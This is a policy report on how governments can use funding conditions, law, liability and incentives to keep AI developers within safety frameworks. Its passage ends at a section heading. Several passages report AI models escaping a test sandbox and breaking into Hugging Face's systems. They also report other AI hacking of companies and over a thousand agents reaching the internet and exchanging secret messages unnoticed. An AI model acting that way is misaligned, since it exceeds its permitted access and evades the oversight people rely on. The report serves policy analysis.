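# Government funding conditions and regulation for keeping AI development within safety frameworks

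## What a safety framework is and what it means to develop AI outside one

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for testing its AI models for severe risks and for responding when a test shows danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and at least eleven other companies have published one, all voluntarily. Governments have since begun to build on these frameworks. A legislature can require developers by law to have one. A public agency can attach a funding condition, a requirement that a recipient accepts in return for public money or another public benefit, such as time on a state-owned supercomputer. Governments also fund safety research to give developers better tests and safeguards to include in their frameworks.

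Whether funding conditions and regulation make AI safer depends on how developers respond. A company may change the way it works, or it may carry on as before in a country, subsidiary or stage of development that the rules don't cover, which is known as displacement. To tell these responses apart, policymakers need to know what a framework contains and what it means to be outside one.

### The parts of a framework

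A current example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published the framework on May 28, 2026, OpenAI said that an older, voluntary document remains the foundation for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

The framework begins with risk domains, the kinds of harm the company looks for. OpenAI names four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as influence operations; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Severe harm includes an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

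OpenAI then runs automated evaluations before release. These measure proxies for a dangerous ability, and human experts may also try to draw that ability out. OpenAI compares the results with tiered thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine. A Tier 2 model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways of prompting it. Harmful manipulation has no table of tiers yet, and OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

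Thresholds matter because of the response attached to them. Under OpenAI's clause, if the risk left over after safeguards is above acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. The clause governs deployment, so it does not by itself stop anyone from training the model. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* goes further, requiring safeguards during development too once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, whatever the company's plans for release. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches what it calls a critical capability level.

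Last, somebody has to make the decision, and at both Anthropic and OpenAI the people who decide work for the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves major development and deployment decisions, reviews large contracts for consistency with the policy and receives reports of noncompliance. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

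Not every framework has all of these parts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found accountability in all twelve but conditions for halting development in only eight. The four policies without such conditions are from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. A government that asks only for "a safety framework" could therefore get one with no conditions for halting development.

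### Four ways of being outside

Some developers have no duty to follow a safety framework. A law binds only the developers it applies to, called covered developers. Legislators often define these with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the law applies. OpenAI points out that its legal framework depends on such thresholds while its voluntary one does not. A company that trains below the threshold, or in a country with no such law, can skip the tests without breaking any rule. Funding conditions have a similar gap because they don't bind developers that take no public benefit.

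A covered developer may also fail to follow its rules. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several points on which the company fell short during the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay but is harder to assess for tests that may have understated what a model could do. A developer that writes its own rules can also remedy a breach by changing the rule, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six on the ground that rushed tests are worse.

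A less visible problem is that a developer can comply fully with a framework whose requirements are too weak. Compliance assurance means checking that a developer follows its own framework, and adequacy assurance means checking that the framework is good enough. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants a federal law, argued that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI also said that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years.

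Anthropic's history gives that charge some support. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rewrite of February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replied that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. That is true, but the freedom to revise is also why a voluntary promise is weak. The rewrite did add new duties, including published risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them. Whether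 the policy as a whole became weaker is therefore a matter of judgment, and no outside body had the authority to make a binding one.

The remaining gap is that a developer can be covered by the rules, comply with them and have a decent framework that still doesn't apply to its riskiest work. The main example is internal use of an unreleased model. OpenAI's legal framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model only if the company determines that it could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models already reported on. That includes, at a minimum, any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

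An incident in July 2026 showed this gap in practice. OpenAI was testing models for offensive cyber skills when they broke out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and got into the systems of the code-hosting company Hugging Face. Because the harm came from a test, a rule about release would not have applied. OpenAI has since changed its position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. By November, OpenAI had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. These are again the company's own rules, open to the objections above.

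The distinctions matter for policy because the problems need different remedies. Wider coverage does not strengthen a weak framework, and a developer that follows a weak framework will pass a compliance audit. A strict rule on release may make things worse in one respect, since it gives a developer a reason to keep a dangerous model in-house and use it there.

### The safety tax

Developers have a motive to stay outside a safety framework because doing so lets them avoid the safety tax, which is the extra expense, time, or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The tax includes staff, tests, delays, and useful answers lost to a cautious model's refusals.

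The size of this tax was guesswork until a figure came out in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber risk. This evidence and the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to slow down. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures: two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the newest models meant for release, a hold on the largest planned training run, and a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A developer that monitored all its work this way, with a fixed number of chips, would get about a sixth less done. OpenAI said it would not pass the monitoring cost on to customers. Anthropic said it did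 not need to slow down.

If two evenly matched developers both spend time and money on safety, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, its rival trains the next model sooner or sells the current one for less, and may use the proceeds to pull further ahead. Each therefore has a reason to cut its safety spending whenever it doubts the other will keep spending, even if both would prefer that neither cut. Anthropic gives this as its reason for dropping the unilateral commitment: if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to delay its work if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

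OpenAI's pause is weak evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. The company accepted a real disadvantage while its main rival carried on, but the pause lasted only two weeks, followed a public breach, and let smaller training jobs continue. It is little indication of whether the company would accept such a disadvantage for years without an accident.

Governments can address the burden of following a safety framework in several ways. They can impose it by law on all covered developers at once, so that none of them gains by avoiding it. They can also compensate developers for it through grants or contracts, and fund research to reduce it.

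### Where the idea came from

The idea of steering AI through government permission and public funding is older than any safety framework. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, collected the early proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, called the survey extensive and noted that the field had grown considerably since.

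Some proposals relied on review boards. Yampolskiy and a co-author suggested boards for AI like those that universities already use to vet medical and social research on human subjects. A board would examine a project and, if it was relevant to AGI, could impose anything from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. It would also encourage work on safety. The jurist Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Another proposal was a treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily suspend a line of research once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern.

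Other writers preferred funding. John McGinnis argued that government should fund safe AGI rather than regulate AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a funder that would act like a venture capitalist, backing promising safety teams and cutting off those that made no significant progress.

Sotala and Yampolskiy saw that boards and funding could serve the same aim, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described as slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Their survey calls this "differential technological progress", though "differential technological development" is now the more common term. Applied to AI, it means advancing safety science faster than capabilities, without necessarily reducing total progress, so that the first superhuman systems are safe.

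The survey acknowledges that it is hard to know which progress to speed up. Better communication networks might make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach. Or the world may become that connected anyway, in which case further advances could make the networks harder to attack. The same doubt applies to AGI research. One can argue for holding it back until the philosophical problems of safe design are solved, or for doing it early, while hardware is primitive and progress would be slow. The Hugging Face breach is a more recent example of the difficulty. Testing a model for dangerous skills is safety work by any ordinary definition, yet the models escaped during such testing, so a funder cannot rely on a project's label when deciding whether to support it.

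The survey considers whether to regulate research and is "generally supportive of regulation, though the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear". It lists serious obstacles: a single country that refuses to cooperate might undo the efforts of all the others, lobbyists shape legislation, and developers who regard the rules as a nuisance may follow only the letter of them. It also gives two reasons for support: many technologies have been successfully regulated internationally, and an AGI arms race would be among the worst possible outcomes.

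Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought regulation of AGI was unlikely in the near future, but California, New York and Illinois have since adopted frontier AI laws, the only American states to do so by ARI's count. Their narrower forecast, that rules on AI applications would probably not extend to basic research, has held up better. OpenAI's legal framework has a similar gap, with weak coverage of internal models.

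### The instruments

Today's governments have more to work with than boards and grants. The instruments differ in what they ask and in who has to answer.

| Instrument | What the government asks | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Follow stated safety rules while using the money | Universities, institutes and companies that accept a grant |
| Government contracts | Meet safety terms for the product and, if the contract reaches that far, for its development | Companies that sell AI to the state |
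| Public infrastructure | Accept safety terms in return for computing power, land or energy | Developers that want access |
| Law | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, or meet a set standard | Every covered developer, with or without public money |
| Safety research funding | Produce better tests and cheaper safeguards | Researchers; developers may use the results or ignore them |

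## Choosing whether to pay, reward, require or forbid

A government that wants safer AI development can pay researchers to work on safety and leave companies alone, reward developers that take precautions, require all developers to take them, or forbid the most dangerous work. How much force it should use depends largely on how dangerous the work is and how much officials can know about the danger in advance.

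### Paying for safe AI

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* that the United States should fund research into "friendly AI" instead of regulating AI. By "friendly AI" he meant AI that will not decide on its own to harm people.

McGinnis thought that no government could enforce a ban. A nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a large infrastructure, yet he believed international bodies still could not verify that nobody was building one. AI with a general human capacity for thought might be developed in many ways, and he wrote that research towards it "can be done in a garage". The technologist Bill Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to pursue dangerous AI. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, and that those who agreed could not tell in advance which discoveries would prove dangerous. He also feared that restraint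 would let worse governments take the lead.

Officials did not know enough to write even lighter rules for what a friendly AI project must do, and they could not offer a prize for success because they had no clear description of it. McGinnis therefore wanted grants modelled on those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that advanced AI and built in safeguards. The programme would start small and grow once it showed results.

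Grants do not bind companies that never apply for them. McGinnis answered that friendly AI could help people find defences against other kinds if it kept a head start in computing power. He also expected better machine analysis to help governments foresee the effects of other fast-moving technologies. After Elon Musk urged American governors to regulate AI, McGinnis repeated his call for grants in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, and also proposed green cards for computer scientists with doctorates.

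The picture of AI being built in a garage no longer fits frontier development. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which a government can find, and this is why legislators can write compute thresholds. The argument that too little is known has held up better, since OpenAI still calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The weakest step is the assumption of a head start. A programme that begins as "quite modest and inexpensive" will not get ahead of private developers, and without a lead it can only produce safety methods that those developers are free to ignore.

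### Building the capacity to regulate

Not knowing what dangers AI will bring can also be a reason for a government to spend money on finding out. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from the possibility that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. They think nobody yet knows what dangers it will bring, some government oversight will eventually be unavoidable, and competent institutions take years to build. They therefore conclude that a government should hold off on strict rules and prepare to write good ones.

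They argue against acting early by citing history. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

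Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market. Nobody seriously argues that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and they expect governments to intervene in AI of similar military importance too. An unprepared government would then regulate hastily and badly.

Preparation, as they describe it, includes reports to a federal agency, protection for whistleblowers, higher pay for government experts and a larger CAISI, the US body that tests advanced models. Later, auditors would check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether the company follows them. The burden on industry looks small. Under the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The expense falls on taxpayers, and here the authors would go much further, funding a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving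 nothing. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times what CAISI receives, and the authors consider even that far too little.

One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they say the government appears to have used powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish the company for its stance in a contract negotiation. They think reporting duties and testing skills are much harder to abuse.

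Deciding when to stop waiting is harder. Winter and Bullock accept that real regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they set no threshold for either. Three months after they published, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A reader of the essay could treat that as the signal to regulate or as one more thing to study. Winter and Bullock like "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, and a government that adopted their strategy would need to write some at the start.

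### Requiring safety frameworks now

The laws in California and New York make frontier developers publish documents much like the frameworks they were already writing voluntarily. Winter and Bullock support such laws mainly as a source of information, while other supporters want the laws to change what companies do.

Their argument begins with the weakness of voluntary promises. Winter and Bullock themselves concede that a group of AI companies might write better standards than a government could, but the group, unlike a law, would have no power over a member that broke them. Representative Greg Casar of Texas made the same point, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

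A framework law also addresses much of McGinnis's worry about officials' ignorance. Officials don't need to know the right precautions, because the developer chooses them and the law requires it to follow them. But a developer that promises more has more promises it could break, so the law also gives developers a reason to promise little.

For this reason some supporters, including ARI, want the law to cover the quality of the framework as well. One federal proposal may move toward this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," along with frontier AI frameworks and independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that would check developers' work. Whoever sets the acceptable level will need the expertise that Winter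 and Bullock want governments to acquire first.

### Forbidding the most dangerous systems

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think that none of these approaches is enough any more. In September 2026 they introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

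Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing one.

The bill's sponsors argue that companies are losing control of their products and have broken their promises about what they would do if that happened. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. All three companies had earlier pledged to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and the sponsors say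 the bill would hold them to those pledges. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and it forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them, even for internal use. It would therefore cover unreleased models, which a rule about release would miss.

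The main objection to the bill is this same breadth. One listed trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in their own press release that current models can already do this, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that frontier developers have today. Another listed trait is the capacity to deceive humans, which would be hard to keep out of any capable general-purpose model. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The sponsors want a pause anyway and may accept outlawing current models, but Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

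The bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought this might win some Republican votes. The narrower bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once without defining.

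### A race between safe and unsafe teams

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show when competition pushes developers into risks that they would all be better off avoiding. In the model, two teams race to dominate a field through AI. In each round, a team plays either SAFE, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. The race lasts W rounds on average, and the first team to finish wins a large prize, B, which the teams share if they finish together. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster occurs with probability p and wipes out everything it gained.

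Teams also earn a little in each round, but this hardly affects the result when the prize is large enough. The table gives a team's average payoff per round, as a fraction of B/W, when an unsafe team moves at 1.5 times the safe speed and runs a 60% risk of disaster.

| The team's choice | Its rival plays SAFE | Its rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.5 | 0 |
| UNSAFE | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe teams split the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize sooner but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Two unsafe teams split that and get 0.3 each. A team does better by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does, but if both play UNSAFE, each gets 0.3 instead of 0.5.

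The general result depends on two thresholds. The first is where two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones, which happens when 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p)/2, or p is above 1 − 1/s. The second concerns what teams actually do. Han and colleagues assume a large population in which teams tend to copy whoever is more successful. There, SAFE has the advantage over UNSAFE only if its total payoff against both kinds of rival is higher. That requires 1/2 to be greater than 3s(1 − p)/2, so p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

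At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that teams choose safety without government help. Below 33%, the teams as a group gain from accepting the risk in exchange for extra speed, so Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. The dilemma zone is between the two thresholds, where safety is better for the group but unsafe teams take over. In the model, a government has a reason to step in only in the dilemma zone.

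The payoffs also imply that part of the dilemma zone needs a milder measure than a penalty. When the risk is above 67%, a team that knew its rival was playing SAFE would do best by playing SAFE too, and it cuts corners only because it cannot be sure what its rival will do. Trustworthy inspections might be enough in such a race.

### What punishments, rewards and pledges do

Han and colleagues then let a safe team punish a rival that has just played UNSAFE. The punishment slows both teams. In the dilemma zone, this generally reduces unsafe play, even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. Stronger punishment works better. If it stops both teams completely, punishers have the advantage over unsafe teams throughout the dilemma zone, because an unsafe team that meets a punisher never reaches the prize.

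If punishment is very effective and punishers give up little to use it, they win in the innovation zone as well, and drive out risk-taking that would have left the teams better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator that could measure the risk would not punish in that zone, but nobody has the data to measure it early in a technology's life.

Rewards avoid this mistake. In the model, a safe team can give up some speed to help another safe team go faster. If a team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to its partner's, rewarding teams have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk is above 44%, compared with 78% for ordinary safe teams. In a simulation with these numbers and a risk of 75%, rewards left fewer unsafe teams than punishment did. However, rewards did better only when they were both large and highly efficient, and punishment worked at least as well over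 most of the dilemma zone.

Teams that give rewards also remain rare, because safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better. A government differs because it pays from its budget and isn't competing in the race.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions are stronger once it is clearly high. This gives some support to McGinnis's 2010 preference for funding over regulation. It also gives some support to advocates of binding rules, if one thinks the risk is now clearly high.

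Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use a later version of the model to look for a policy that works when the risk is unknown. In their paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, two teams can sign a pledge to play SAFE. If one breaks the pledge, the other team or an outside institution can slow the offender down. Nobody punishes a team that declines to sign.

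Refusing the pledge brings no advantage in speed, because a team that is willing to sign also plays UNSAFE when its rival refuses. When the risk is low, most teams stay out and innovate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that sign and punish cheats become dominant, and at higher risks teams play SAFE without a pledge. Pledges backed by punishment work better than punishment alone, with less over-regulation when the risk is low and less unsafe play in the dilemma zone. Institutional enforcement gives similar results. If the punishment is inefficient, though, some teams sign and then cheat.

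Anthropic follows some of this logic by refusing to bind only itself. But the mechanism also needs a rival that has signed the same pledge and a penalty for breaking it, and Anthropic's policy has neither. A government could supply the penalty by turning pledges into contracts. It would also have to detect breaches, whereas in the model everyone sees them immediately.

### How well the model fits today's industry

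Safety measures do slow developers down. If OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead were the only slowdown, an unsafe team would move 1.2 times as fast, and the dilemma zone would run from a 17% risk of disaster to 72%. This is only an illustration, since tests and delays add to the slowdown and computing power is not the same as speed. But it suggests that even a modest slowdown can leave a wide dilemma zone.

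Other assumptions fit AI development less well. Teams in the model compete for one final prize, but developers today sell each AI model along the way, which weakens the pressure to win regardless of the risk. Each team in the basic model is either always safe or always unsafe, whereas OpenAI slowed down after an accident and then resumed. Choosing SAFE removes all risk in the model, which no existing framework does. Teams can also see what their rivals did in the previous round, while much of the riskiest work in real companies happens on internal AI models that outsiders never see.

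The most important assumption is that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues argue that AI risk falls mainly on individual developers and users, but a bioweapon or a model that escapes control would harm people who had no part in the race. Suppose a disaster also does outsiders harm worth ten times the prize. At a speed of 1.5, society prefers safety once the risk passes 3% instead of 33%. The developers' own threshold stays at 78%, because they do not bear the extra loss. Almost all of the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone, and the danger of over-regulation nearly disappears. The warning about punishing useful risk-taking therefore applies to products whose failures mostly hurt their makers, and much less to the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

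### Certification and liability

If developers ignore harm to outsiders, a government can make them pay for it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for harm those systems caused, so they would owe damages however careful they had been. The victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies that designed, made or sold the system. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

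The scheme rewards certified developers and leaves the others facing a threat of lawsuits that grows with the danger of their technology. The maker of a harmless program expects few lawsuits and loses little by skipping certification, while the maker of a dangerous one has a strong reason to apply. This avoids the difficulty with punishment in the race model, because officials don't need to know the risk of every technology in advance.

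Governments need to know what a safe system looks like before they can certify one. Some proposals would give much of that work to private verifiers. Winter and Bullock like the basic idea but note that a competent government office would still have to license and supervise the verifiers.

They argue that the prospect of large damages under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, is one of the main deterrents to companies building AI that could harm many people. Without it, they argue, a company is unlikely to take as much care as society would want. On this reasoning, the risky part of certification is the safe harbour, which weakens that deterrent by shielding a developer from liability if it meets a set standard.

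Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $5 million would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. A developer with complete immunity for meeting a standard would buy it only if the standard required it. Standards for a fast-moving technology go out of date quickly, and this kind of safe harbour removes one of the main reasons to exceed them.

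Defenders of Scherer's scheme can reply that it limits liability without removing it, and that developers won't volunteer for certification unless they get something for it. A court could still find a developer negligent for refusing to spend $5 million to prevent $10 million in expected harm. This is a good answer in principle, but the victim would have to prove the case with evidence held mostly by the company, and a judge might take the certificate itself as proof of reasonable care. A legislature could reduce these problems by making certificates expire after a short time and cancelling the protection of any developer that hid test results.

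Neither strict liability nor negligence does much to deter the largest harms. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. In the race model, the unsafe winner loses all its gains in a disaster anyway, so an order to compensate the victims affects its decisions only if it has other assets or insurance. For harms on that scale, a government would have to either require developers to carry insurance or impose rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

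## Working out which developers depend on government

Unlike a law, a funding condition binds only the developers that accept it. Before drafting a condition, an official needs to know what each kind of developer would lose by refusing.

### The acceptance test

A developer that acts in its own interest accepts a condition when

value of the benefit − value of the best substitute > extra cost of complying.

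The left-hand side is what the developer loses by refusing. It is also the government's leverage, because it limits how much the required precautions can cost the developer. Suppose a state offers a laboratory $1 million worth of time on a public supercomputer, and a cloud company would give it $600,000 worth with no conditions. The state's leverage is $400,000, so the laboratory will accept safety rules that cost it $300,000 but refuse rules that cost $500,000.

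Complying with a funding condition costs a developer little if the condition covers only the funded project. If it covers everything the company builds, the cost rises with the size of the company, while the benefit of the funding stays the same.

A funding condition burdens a developer only to the extent that it requires changes. A developer that already follows a good safety framework gives up almost nothing by promising to continue, so it will accept the condition without changing what it does. Careless developers would have to change the most, so they are the most likely to refuse. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a condition is working.

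LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the US government's existing powers and rates funding conditions among the more promising ones. How easily a developer could refuse such conditions depends on what the government is offering.

| What governments supply | Who needs it most | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | University laboratories | Corporate or charitable funding |
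| Contracts | Defence contractors, some start-ups | Private customers |
| Land, permits and grid connections | Data-centre builders and the developers that rent from them | Another site, or a private power plant |
| Loans and tax relief | Chip makers, data-centre builders, start-ups short of capital | Private lenders and investors |
| Export licences | Chip makers, developers that sell models abroad | Customers at home |
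| Legal access to a market | Every company that sells there | Other markets |

### Public and private money

American agencies spent about $3.9 billion on AI research in the 2024 fiscal year and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). For 2026 the president asked for just over $2.8 billion. Actual spending will probably be higher, because Congress gave more than the president had requested to all five agencies examined in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, got $8.75 billion for all its work, though the president had requested $3.9 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals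 for Research Cuts*.

European budgets are smaller. In 2021 the European Union planned to put at least €1 billion a year into AI through its research and digital programmes, not counting member states' own spending. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has budgeted about £1.6 billion for AI over four years.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its spending commitments are far larger than its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, excluding an estimated $150 billion or more in payments for computing power.

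| Sum | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's revenue in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value of one Pentagon contract with a leading developer | $0.2 billion | 1.2% |
| US federal AI research, 2026 request | $2.8 billion | 17% |
| US federal AI research, 2025 estimate | $4.2 billion | 25% |
| US federal AI contracts, money obligated as of 2026 | $7.2 billion | 42% |
| US federal AI contracts, potential value as of 2026 | $91.8 billion | 5.4 times |
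| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $895 billion | 53 times |

The table is only a guide to scale, because the sums cover different periods and Anthropic's commitments stretch over many years. Still, a year of American, EU and British research funding totals well under half of what one company earned in three months.

Contracts look like the exception. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives both totals. The larger one counts everything the government might eventually buy under its existing contracts. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) attributes 98.9% of this potential value to the Pentagon, so very little of it gives civilian agencies any leverage. The firms with the largest totals are established contractors such as Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton. None of them is a frontier developer, though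 some may build on frontier developers' models.

### One contract and one grant

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The documents became public through a lawsuit described by Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The full $200 million would have equalled 14% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when it signed, but only 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026. The government's financial leverage shrank by more than 90% in a year because Anthropic's revenue grew while the contract stayed the same size.

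Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Even if the Pentagon paid the whole $200 million within a year and all of it was profit, a company-wide safety condition would have to cost less than 0.3% of revenue to be worth accepting. If a developer spent just a tenth of its revenue on computing power for work that it monitored, a 20% overhead like OpenAI's would cost 2% of revenue, nearly seven times that limit.

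A contract can be worth more to a developer than the payment, because it may also bring prestige, influence over policy or a route to other government customers. Those gains would have to be very large to close a gap of this size.

Suppose a university laboratory spends $2 million a year, $1.4 million of it from federal grants. If it refused the grants, it would lose 70% of its budget. If a company offered to replace half the grant money, the laboratory would still lose 35%. It would probably accept strict rules rather than lay off a third of its staff.

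University laboratories don't train the most capable models. Federal research money is also meant to go where companies are not already spending, since the National Science and Technology Council says it is for research that "intentionally complements industry investments". But the National AI Research Institutes, which NSF supports, bring universities together with companies and nonprofits, so a condition on an institute's funding could also cover its partners' joint work.

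The government's leverage through grants is also spread across agencies. By the Council's figures for 2025, the National Institutes of Health spent the most on AI research, about $1.3 billion, much of it for work on large medical datasets. NSF came second with about $0.9 billion. If only NSF adopted a safety condition, nearly four-fifths of federal AI research money would not be covered.

### When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

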